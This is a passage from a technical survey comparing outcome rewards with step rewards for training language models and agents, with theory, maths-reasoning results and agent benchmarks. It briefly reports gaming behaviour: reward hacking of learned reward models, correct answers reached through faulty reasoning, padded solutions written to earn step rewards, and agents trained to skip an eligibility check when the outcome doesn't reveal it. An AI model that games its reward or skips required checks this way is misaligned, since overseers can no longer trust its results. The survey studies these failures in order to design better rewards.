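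Outcome supervision is therefore no harder statistically than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon H is the number of steps in a run. For a given accuracy, the number of runs in the bound grows with H³, which is 1,000 for ten steps and a million for 100. This bound is an upper limit, so the learner may need far fewer runs.

The result also has three main assumptions: the runs come from a policy that doesn't change during learning, the true reward function is among the candidates, and C is not too large. C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the policy that collected the data did.

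The ten-choice task shows how much depends on C. If the recorded runs come from random guessing and the reward is the share of choices that were right, the state only has to record which choice comes next. An ideal policy always makes the right choice and random guessing makes it half the time, so C is 2.

If the reward is instead 1 only when all ten choices are right, the state must also record whether the agent has made a mistake. The ideal policy always reaches the tenth choice without a mistake and gets it right. Random guessing does so once in 1,024 runs on average, so C is 1,024, and it doubles with each additional choice.

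Language-model agents usually resemble the second case. Their state is the entire transcript so far, so covering each state and action amounts to covering complete runs, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem still holds, but C may grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Step rewards wouldn't necessarily help the learner here. In the theorem, they are just the parts that add up to the total. In the all-or-nothing version of the ten-choice task, they are nine zeros followed by the final result, so seeing them would give the learner no extra information. The confirmations in the earlier example are more useful because they come from someone who already knows the right choices.

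*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar near-equivalence for learners that collect their own data, provided a related measure of coverage is bounded. It also constructs two-step tasks in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, the number of runs a learner needs grows roughly as d², but with only the total reward it grows exponentially with d. Outcome rewards may therefore not be enough even when runs are short.

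### Finding the step that was at fault

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by asking how many final results it takes to tell whether a particular step was sound or faulty, rather than by looking for a good policy.

The argument follows the effect of the step through the rest of the run. Let Δ² measure how much a fault at step t changes the distribution of states immediately afterwards. At each later step, runs that started differently may end up in similar states, and at most a share η of the difference survives. By the end of an H-step run, at most η^(H − t) × Δ² is left. To tell the two cases apart with a total error rate of at most ε, the number of results n must satisfy

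n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

The number of results needed to identify a fault grows exponentially with the number of steps after it. Solving the formula for distance gives a "critical horizon", the furthest from the end that a given number of results can identify a fault. With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is roughly 110 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 steps if η is 0.7.

Intermediate checks shorten the distance between a step and the result used to evaluate it. If every step loses information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks are best for the step farthest from the next check. In a 100-step run with η = 0.9, evaluating the start of the run from the final result takes about 2,700 times as many samples as evaluating it from a check at step 25. Three checks, at steps 25, 50 and 75, would leave every step at most 25 steps before a check or the final result. A developer may therefore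 get most of the benefit from checking a few milestones, without a judge for every step.

Emadi's result doesn't contradict the theorem by Jia and colleagues. Emadi points out that the theorem requires bounded coverage, but in deep processes where each step may fail, the coverage measure grows exponentially with the number of steps.

A fault whose trace has almost vanished by the end has had almost no effect on the chance of success. For a step 100 steps from the end, with η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, the formula implies that a fault changes the success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the only goal is to succeed more often, failing to detect such a fault does little harm. An early mistake that ruins the whole run, such as looking up the wrong customer, leaves a much stronger trace in the results.

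Emadi also argues that running the same task many times offers limited relief, and applies this to GRPO. If the results of W runs from the same starting point have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With ρ = 0.2, 500 runs are worth about five. But runs that a model samples separately from the same starting point are independent once that point is fixed, and Emadi's own assumptions allow for this. The limit applies when the runs share some further source of randomness or influence one another, so it is a weaker objection to GRPO than the figure suggests.

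Another warning in the paper applies directly to step scores. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, it gets 99 steps right on average, but only 37% of its runs are free of errors. Adding up step scores rewards the average number of correct steps, but someone who needs every step to be right cares about the share of error-free runs.

### Progress signals and path constraints

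All of these results concern training. They don't apply to every use of a step check:

| Use of the step check | What it changes | Does the comparison with dense rewards apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring finished runs | Nothing in the agent | No |
| Giving the agent feedback during a run | That run, through new information | No, because the model stays the same |
| Rewarding progress in training | How quickly the model learns the original goal | Yes |
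| Penalising broken rules in training | The goal itself | Only in part |

Measurement alone doesn't make an agent more reliable, because someone still has to act on the findings.

The last two uses are easy to confuse because the same program can serve both. A progress signal divides the original goal into smaller pieces. Finding the order and reading the fee matter because the correct refund depends on them. Dense rewards address this situation, in which an agent rewarded only for correct refunds would eventually have to learn those steps anyway.

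A path constraint is a rule about how the agent may do the task, and breaking it can leave the result unchanged. In the refund with no restocking fee, an agent gets a reward of 1 whether or not it checks eligibility. If each step also lowers the reward by 0.01 for time and computing, the six-step run with the check scores 0.94 and the five-step run without it scores 0.95, so training favours skipping the check. More data doesn't help, because the final result doesn't show whether the agent checked.

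Potential-based shaping can't correct this, because it subtracts the same constant from both runs and leaves the shortcut ahead by 0.01. Such bonuses never change which policy is best, which makes them safe but also useless for enforcing a rule that the outcome doesn't reflect. Enforcing that rule requires a reward that changes the ranking, such as a penalty of 0.5 for skipping the check, which would lower the shortcut's score to 0.45.

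The learned reward in Agarwal and colleagues' work changes the ranking among successful runs, but it wouldn't reliably help here. They selected the reward by how well the model trained with it did on new questions. Testing on new questions exposes a program that confuses gold with silver medals, since it will give a wrong answer for some other table. It would also expose a skipped eligibility check if some of the new cases had fees, but not a skipped identity check if every test customer was genuine.

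Whoever sets a penalty also has to decide how much following the rule matters relative to success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of cases if it ignores a rule and in 80% if it follows it. With a penalty of 0.1 per violation, ignoring the rule still earns a higher average reward, 0.85 compared with 0.80. The penalty has to exceed 0.15 before following the rule earns more. A gate sets the reward to 0 after any violation, so nobody has to calculate this amount.

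But a gate makes the reward sparser. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs and follows the rule in a tenth of those successes, only 5% of its runs receive any reward. The share of eight-run groups with no signal rises from 0.8% to 66%. Checking the steps here slows learning at first, the opposite of what one would expect from the comparison with dense rewards. The developer may still want the gate, because without it training would also reward the 45% of runs that succeed but break the rule.

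## Step rewards in mathematical reasoning

Researchers first directly compared step and outcome feedback on maths problems. A program can check the final answer, and a person can check each line of the working. The steps are lines of text rather than tool calls, but as with agents, developers can reward the result, the steps, or both.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

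For the outcome-based version, the model attempted each problem 96 times. The researchers then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

They also trained two reward models. An outcome reward model learns from final answers to predict whether a solution will turn out right. A process reward model learns from labels on each step, here almost 10,000 human judgments, to predict whether the steps so far are correct. In the tests, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model:

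| Training | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
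| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone gave nearly as many correct answers as imitation, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. In one case, the mathematical equivalent of a corrupt success, the solution claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. The reasoning error rates are rough estimates because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a solution, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

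The last two rows are closer to a test of step rewards, because imitating a human solution differs from earning a reward for each step. They show no advantage for the process reward model. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the labels on individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the kind of final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was apparently easier for it than working out the answer, so it learned to check steps without being trained on step labels.

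The researchers warn that this finding may not carry over to other fields. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other fields bad conduct can improve the result. For example, if an agent skips an eligibility check but still issues the correct refund, training a reward model on final results would not teach it to penalize the skipped check.

### Choosing among many solutions

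Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more human feedback. Labellers at OpenAI's request marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step in most cases. The process reward model learned to predict these labels. It scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct:

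score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with step probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.5 scores 0.47, so one doubtful step is enough to push it down the ranking.

GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model picked the highest-scoring one, which was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model picked a correct answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

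The two reward models had learned from different data. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Step labels still gave better results than outcome labels for every amount of data. The advantage was small when there was little step feedback, which they believe explains why Uesato and colleagues hadn't found one.

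These results concern choosing among solutions, although the paper is often cited as if they concerned training the model that writes them. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left that model unchanged. On one trigonometry problem, only 0.1% of its attempts succeeded, but the process reward model still found a correct solution among the 1,860 attempts. A single new attempt afterwards would still have had a 0.1% chance of success.

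Selection also demands less of a reward model than training does, because the reward model only has to rank solutions that the model would write anyway. In training, the model changes in whatever way raises its score, so a mistake that the reward model fails to detect can become more common. In one problem, two people exchange coloured balls, and the task is to find the probability that their bags end up with the same contents. The process reward model accepted an answer of 1/6, although the correct answer was 1/3 and a counting error had halved it. In selection, such an error affects only that one problem, whereas in training it would reinforce the faulty way of counting.

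### Estimating step values without human labels

Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a simple procedure: stop a solution partway, let a model finish it several times, and count how many of the continuations reach the known answer. The value of the partial solution is then

value = correct continuations / all continuations

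Suppose a train ticket costs €60 and children pay half. The question is what two adults and three children pay, and the answer is €210. A model writes a solution with a mistake in the second step, and the procedure samples eight continuations from each point:

| Solution so far | Correct continuations | Value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | – |
| Two adults pay 2 × 60 = €120 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
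| Three children pay 3 × 60 = €180 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| The total is €300 | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.125 |

The change in value can serve as the reward for each step, which gives the second step most of the penalty. The changes add up to −0.5, the final result of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5. This is the same telescoping sum as in potential-based shaping.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their reward model on a cruder version, which labels a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. In the example, the faulty second step would count as good because one continuation corrected the mistake.

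*Math-Shepherd* also includes an early test of training with these scores. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 81.8%, and step rewards raised it to 84.1%. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with outcome rewards and to 33.0% with step rewards. A second model also gained more from step rewards than from outcome rewards, by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH.

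But the step rewards took far more computing to prepare. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight continuations per step, which would be more than ten million continuations even at only three steps per solution. The comparison doesn't show what the outcome-based version could have achieved with the same resources.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search for the first error in a solution. The procedure samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. A solution with 16 steps then needs about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. The search has the same weakness as the crude labels, because a continuation that repairs a mistake sends it to the wrong half.

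### Why DeepSeek trained without step rewards

In early 2025, DeepSeek published an influential argument against process reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on the company's reasoning model, gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
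3. A learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek instead used programs that checked the final answer and the format. During this training, the first version of the model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. The starting rate matters because a model can learn from outcome rewards only if some of its attempts succeed. DeepSeek used GRPO with groups of 16 attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a 15.6% chance of success, about 93% of groups will contain at least one correct solution.

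DeepSeek's paper gives no figures for its unsuccessful trials with process reward models, and it cautions that these failures don't prove the approach can't work. DeepSeek found them good at ranking finished solutions, which agrees with the results of Lightman and colleagues, but the models' benefit in training was small relative to the computing required.

The first reason is weaker for agents, since tool calls divide a run into clear steps. The second applies to some steps more than others, because a program can verify that an eligibility check took place but not that a search was worthwhile. The third applies more to learned reward models and LLM judges than to fixed rules, although a model can also learn to exploit a rule.

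### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far to find out whether step rewards are worth the computation they use. They carried out 1,668 training runs on six small models, allowing competing methods the same number of generated tokens and the same training time. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. They tested step rewards on four of the models and used all six to study the choice of training problems.

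For each update, the model wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems. The baseline was ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer. The other method added a step reward. To compute it, Singh and colleagues cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in value, as in the train-ticket example.

That makes 20 continuations per solution. Each covers only the rest of the solution, about half of it on average if the cuts are evenly spaced, so together they are about as long as ten extra solutions. The continuations should therefore use about 10/11 of the tokens, or 91%, which matches the share they used in practice. A budget of 12.25 million tokens was enough for 584 updates with the baseline but only 50 with the step reward.

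The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main model in these tests, depend entirely on what the two methods have in common:

| Held equal | Accuracy with the step reward, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |

The deficit is smaller at equal training time than at equal token count because some tokens take less time to process. Software can generate continuations in large batches, and the model never trains on them. With the same number of tokens, a run with the step reward took 0.14 hours and a baseline run took 0.43 hours. The deficit at equal training time, 7.8 points, is more relevant to a developer who pays by the hour.

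The result is fairly robust. On twelve new random seeds, the deficit at equal tokens was 14.9 points, and the baseline also scored higher at equal training time on all twelve. Three other models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, had deficits of 8 to 10 points at equal tokens. Training on GSM8K instead of MATH gave a deficit of 9.8 points.

Earlier papers often compared methods after the same number of updates. By that standard, the step reward would have looked like an improvement.

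### How a reward can point the right way and still lose

Singh and colleagues tested whether the step reward was simply inaccurate. They compared the direction in which each update moved the model's parameters with a separate estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. They looked only at the part of the update that comes from giving different credit to different parts of a solution, which the baseline can't produce. The cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. It fell to about zero when they shuffled the step credits within each solution, so the step reward did contain information about which parts of a solution helped.

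By a measure that also accounts for noise, an update with the step reward was 1.56 times as efficient as a baseline update. But it used about 11 times as many tokens, so its efficiency per token was only 0.145 times the baseline's. By this measure, a developer would get more from using the same tokens for about 11 baseline updates than for one update with the step reward.

A reward can also do worse than another with the same number of updates. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues tested different weights for the step reward, training for 32 updates with a higher learning rate. At low weights, accuracy stayed within three points of the baseline. At a high weight, it ended 12.4 points lower, even though the similarity to the estimated best direction stayed above 0.96.

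This is possible because the best direction holds only for a small move from the current model, and a large move in the same direction can make the results worse. With the high weight, the model's outputs drifted much further from those of the original model and became more random. Singh and colleagues regard these changes as consistent with optimizing the reward too hard. A test of direction at the start of training can't detect this problem.

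### Limits of the result

These experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and short training runs. The main model could write only 380 tokens per solution, and 73% of its first attempts hit that limit, so part of what it learned was to finish within the limit. When Singh and colleagues allowed 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points.

The problems also suited outcome rewards because each had a numerical answer that a program could check, and the models could already solve some of them. The baseline would learn little from tasks where almost every attempt fails. Sampling continuations would help on those tasks only if some partial solutions led to success, since a value of zero at every step is no more informative than a failed result.

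Continuations could require much more computation for agents. With c evenly spaced cuts and k continuations from each, the extra text is about k × c / 2 times the length of the original run. For a run of 100 steps, a single continuation from every intermediate step would add about 50 times the original text. Each continuation would also need its own copy of the database, files and other tools, restored to their state at the step where it begins.

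### Cheaper step signals

The simplest saving is to sample fewer continuations. Singh and colleagues tried this on twelve seeds. The last two columns show accuracy compared with the baseline:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on continuations | Updates | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
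| 1 | 70% | 163 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

An estimate from a single continuation is very rough because it can only be 0 or 1. This mattered little, because sampling noise made up only about 4% of the variation in the updates even with four continuations. Most of the remaining deficit came from the tokens.

Another study, with the longer 768-token limit, gave four variants as much training time as the baseline. The variant with four continuations scored 3.3 points below the baseline. The variant with one continuation scored 1.1 points below it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A variant modelled on VinePPO, an existing method, which takes four training steps on each batch of solutions, also scored 1.1 points below. The fourth variant trained on the continuations instead of discarding them, but this made each update so slow that it scored 5.2 points below.

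None of the variants beat the baseline, but Singh and colleagues adapted published methods to their own setup instead of reproducing them exactly. The original VinePPO paper reported better results than GRPO, with nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned for the task.

Singh and colleagues estimated step values without any continuations by training a simple predictor, called a critic, to estimate the chance of success from the model's internal state. The critic learned about steps from the final results of earlier attempts, as the theorem by Jia and colleagues suggests is possible. One version used the change in predicted value as a step reward and finished 0.4 points below the baseline at equal tokens, a difference that could be chance. Another subtracted the predicted value from the final reward and finished 0.7 points above the baseline. But fitting the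 critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the two versions finished 1.2 and 0.7 points below the baseline.

The same kind of predictor was more useful for choosing which problems to train on. When Singh and colleagues favoured problems with a predicted success rate near one half, accuracy rose by 0.8 points with the same number of tokens and by 0.5 points in the same time. The gain was modest, and a better learning rate gave the baseline nearly the same improvement.

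A process reward model takes compute to train, but it can then score a solution without generating continuations. However, it may give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes PROGRS, which adjusts the step scores according to whether the final answer was right. For example, if three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, subtracting their average leaves +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The adjusted scores can still favour the better attempts, but they average zero across the wrong solutions. The method improved accuracy on several maths benchmarks, and the paper recommends using process rewards only as relative signals of this kind.

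Step rewards are easiest to produce when a worked solution already exists. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, using a program to compare the model's calculations with those in the reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. The model trained this way answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for the final answer.

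Nearly ten points is a large difference, and the step reward required no continuations. However, it also used information about how a person had solved each problem, which the outcome reward lacked. Some of the variation may be due to chance. A mixture of 10% step reward and 90% outcome reward reached only 49.3%, less than either reward alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals.

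The step reward didn't make the reasoning sounder, either. In a sample of 45 problems, 56% of solutions were logically well formed before training, 40% after training on final answers, and 22% after training on step rewards. The model trained on step rewards had learned to write long solutions with many calculations, some of which repeated or contradicted one another. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward avoided most of this. With it, 60% of solutions were well formed and 61.1% of answers on the full test were correct.

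## Training agents with rewards for their steps

In Singh and colleagues' maths experiments, step rewards did worse mainly because the model had to generate so much extra text to compute them. Agents' runs often contain signals that take less computation to obtain, such as a search that brings the agent closer to the right answer or a customer's report that a repair worked. Researchers have turned several such signals into training rewards, with mixed results.

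### Rewarding each search

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, trained a system called M-ASK to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A single model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays five roles: it plans, chooses searches, summarises the results, updates a set of notes and writes the answer. During training, it also writes a provisional answer after every search. A program compares this answer with the correct one and gives it an F1 score, which measures how many words they share. The reward for a turn is the change in the score:

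reward for turn t = F1(answer after turn t) − F1(answer after turn t − 1)

Suppose an agent is asked where a film's director was born. Its first search finds the director's name and its second finds the birthplace. If the provisional answer is wrong until the second search, the searches earn rewards of 0 and 1. The first search still gets credit because the training method also counts later rewards.

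If later rewards count in full, the step rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the model's initial guess. This is the same telescoping sum as in potential-based shaping, so the agent gains no reward from searches that don't improve its final score.

To measure the effect, the researchers also trained M-ASK with only the final score as the reward. Search-r1, an earlier system in which one agent does everything, provides a useful comparison:

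| System | Reward | F1, single-hop questions | F1, multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-ASK | Every turn | 58.6 | 43.7 |
| M-ASK | Final answer only | 54.7 | 28.5 |
| Search-r1 | Final answer only | 54.9 | 35.6 |

Removing the turn rewards lowered performance by 3.9 points on single-hop questions, which need one fact, and by 15.2 points on multi-hop questions, which require combining several. This is expected, because credit assignment is harder in longer runs.

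But without turn rewards, M-ASK scored 7 points lower on multi-hop questions than the simpler Search-r1. Part of the 15-point loss probably comes from M-ASK's design, since one final score is a poor training signal for five roles. The full system beat Search-r1 by 8 points, and some of that gain may come from its summaries and notes.

M-ASK was also more stable in training than Search-r1. Within 1,000 updates, performance collapsed to almost zero in nine of ten Search-r1 runs and in none of ten M-ASK runs. The two systems differ in design, output length and rewards, so this comparison can't show which difference prevented the collapse.

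### Credit from the customer's reply

A customer-service agent has no provisional answer to score. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, instead use the customer's next message as evidence about what the agent has just done. In their method, Faca, a language model plays the customer and attaches a label, hidden from the agent, to each message it writes.

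A label counts as +1 if the customer confirms something, ends the conversation or supplies information the agent asked for. It counts as −1 if the customer asks for clarification, objects to a proposal or has a change of mind. Vague replies count as 0. Faca compares each reaction with those at the same point in other attempts at the task and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage

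The method needs no extra runs, because the simulated customer produces the label along with the message. Zhao and colleagues compared it with training on outcomes alone, using the same starting model, simulator and settings. They trained each version three times on airline and retail tasks, then tested it on nine sets of tasks from the τ-bench family. The first and fourth rows below are their averages, and the others follow from their results for each set:

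| Model and tasks | Success, outcome reward only | Success, with reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all nine sets | 34.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, two telecom sets | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, other seven sets | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, all nine sets | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, two telecom sets | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, other seven sets | 43.7% | 44.0% |

The overall gains are 5.9 and 10.2 percentage points, and Faca scored higher in every matched pair of training runs. But telecom accounts for about two thirds of the gain in the smaller model and nearly all of it in the larger one.

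Telecom customers operate their own phones, so their replies often show whether the agent's last instruction worked. In one pair of 14B runs, the Faca-trained agent solved 73 telecom tasks that the other agent failed. In 68 of them, the other agent had reached its error limit. In the example Zhao and colleagues describe, it kept trying to use tools that only the customer could operate.

Another test with the 8B model shows that the content and timing of the reactions matter. The average over the nine sets was 39.4% when each reaction counted towards the turn before it, 33.9% when the researchers shifted the reactions by one turn, and 32.7% when they randomised them. Outcome rewards alone gave 34.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

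Reactions can only reflect what the customer notices. A customer who receives the correct refund will probably confirm it whether or not the agent checked eligibility, so Faca would give the agent +1 either way.

### When a reward for lookups backfired

The refund desk could give its agent a small reward for every lookup. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) tried this with τ-bench's airline agent in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, and the agent became worse than it was before training.

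Their program compared each tool call with a reference list for the task. An exact match earned 1.0, a lookup 0.3, and any other change to the database 0.1. The training method, a variant of GRPO, turns these rewards into advantages in two steps. It first compares the reward at each turn with the rewards at the same turn in other attempts. It then adds up these step advantages from the current turn to the end and adds the advantage for the final result:

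advantage of turn k = (step advantage k + … + last step advantage) + outcome advantage

Suppose the agent attempts a task four times and begins each attempt by looking up the customer. All four lookups earn 0.3, which is also the group's mean, so their step advantage is 0. A larger reward wouldn't raise the advantage, because the mean would rise with it. In practice the attempts differed a little, and the average step advantage of a lookup was about +0.05.

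Now suppose that two of the four attempts fail. The mean result is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.58, so each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.58 = −0.87. Leaving aside later steps, a lookup in a failed attempt gets

0.05 − 0.87 = −0.82

Training therefore makes the lookup less likely, even though it was correct and the designers had given it a positive reward. Modecrua and colleagues calculated the averages for each kind of turn:

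| Kind of turn | Original reward | Step advantage | Total advantage | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference call | 1.0 | +1.22 | +1.22 | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 0.5 to 0.99 | +0.11 | −0.11 | 0.5 or more |
| Lookup | 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 | +0.03 | −1.45 | −0.1 |
| Call that returns an error | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.1 |

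The negative total for other database changes was appropriate because almost all of them occurred in failed runs. For lookups and partial matches, the total had the opposite sign from what the designers intended.

The researchers' repair, Iterative Reward Calibration, bases each reward on how well that kind of turn distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. Lookups were equally common in both, so their reward became 0. Other database changes received a small penalty. The researchers also fixed errors in how calls were matched with the reference list, for example by treating the text "123" and the number 123 as equal.

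They changed the advantage formula as well:

advantage of turn k = compare(later step rewards + final result, both discounted) + 0.3 × outcome advantage

Here "compare" means comparing with the group, as in GRPO. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the final result counts for 35% of its full value ten turns before the end. The separate outcome advantage in the example shrinks from −0.87 to −0.26. When Modecrua and colleagues applied this formula to 5,952 recorded runs, no kind of turn had a total advantage with the wrong sign.

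They tested the trained agents on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, four times each:

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Original step rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Original step rewards, new formula | – | 56.5% |
| Calibrated step rewards, new formula | 66.7% | 69.5% |

With the larger model, the original step rewards scored 14 points lower than outcome rewards. After the repair, they scored 1.5 points higher, a difference of three runs out of 200. Pass^4 apparently improved more, from 44% to 53%, but 53% of 50 tasks is 26.5 tasks, so that figure can't come from the test as described.

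The reversed signs explain little of the 14-point gap. Outcome rewards also make every lookup in a failed run less likely, and make lookups in a successful run more likely. Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5% of the gap, or 0.7 points, to the reversal. They attribute 25% to updates spent on uninformative turns, and 70% to a lower learning rate in the run with step rewards. That run also had 187 updates instead of 60. The experiment shows that plausible step rewards don't guarantee a better agent, but it doesn't isolate the harm they do.

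*C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error, in which training reinforces the bad steps in a successful run. Correcting the credit for those steps improved performance on several benchmarks, but adding the same information as a reward, at each turn or at the end, didn't consistently help. How a training method uses information about steps can therefore matter as much as the information itself.

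### Step rewards for exploring, outcome rewards for learning

A step reward can also be useful early in training and harmful later. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to divide the final result of a run into scores for its steps. They used these scores as the only reward for an agent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, while its step reward kept rising.

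Their method, Reward-Swap Policy Optimization (RSPO), uses the step rewards only to find new ways of doing the task:

1. A copy of the agent trains on step rewards for three updates.
2. The copy attempts some tasks, and a program replaces its step rewards with the actual results.
3. The original agent trains on outcome rewards for three updates. One eighth of its data comes from the copy's best runs and the rest from its own.
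4. The cycle starts again with the updated agent.

A misleading step reward can still waste the copy's attempts, but it can't make a failed run count as a success.

Adding RSPO to GRPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on WebShop from 65.1% to 70.6%, and adding it to PPO, an older algorithm, raised the rate from 57.3% to 69.3%. With the 7B model, the gains ranged from 1.8 to 6.5 points across two benchmarks and three algorithms. Each result is an average of three training runs, and the variation between runs was often as large as the gain.

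Liu and colleagues gave each method 150 updates, but they counted only updates to the final agent. They left out the copy's training and attempts, so the comparison favours RSPO, just as equal updates favoured step rewards in mathematics. One control partly addresses this problem. When they trained the copy on outcome rewards instead, the final agent succeeded in 64.1% of WebShop tasks, slightly less than with plain GRPO, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

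*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses step scores to guide exploration. Its method scores unfinished runs and starts new branches from the promising ones. This improved results by up to 5.0 points on software repair and 9.3 points on FrozenLake, a game where the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole.

### When a step signal adds anything

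GRPO learns nothing from a group of runs that all receive the same reward. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use this fact to work out when a step signal can help. Let O be the outcome reward of a run, Φ its total step score and β the weight of that score, so that the combined reward is R = O + βΦ. The variance of R within a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

The covariance is positive if successful runs tend to have higher step scores, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. When all runs fail or all succeed, O is the same for every run, so the first and last terms are 0 and only β² Var(Φ) remains. The step signal can then help only if it differs between runs.

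For example, suppose four refund attempts all fail. Let Φ be −1 for a run that breaks a rule and 0 for one that doesn't, and let β be 0.5. If two runs break the rule, Var(Φ) is 0.25 and Var(R) is 0.0625, so the model can learn to prefer the two runs that didn't. If all four break it, Var(R) is 0 and the model still learns nothing from the group.

Li and Shi argue that penalties usually pass this test, because some runs contain the bad action and others don't. Rewards for progress often fail it on hard tasks. In software repair, the obvious measure of progress is the share of failing tests that the agent fixes. But two thirds of the 48 tasks they examined had only one failing test, so this share was the same as the final result. On the other tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in 156 runs. A developer can check for this problem before training by sampling a few runs.

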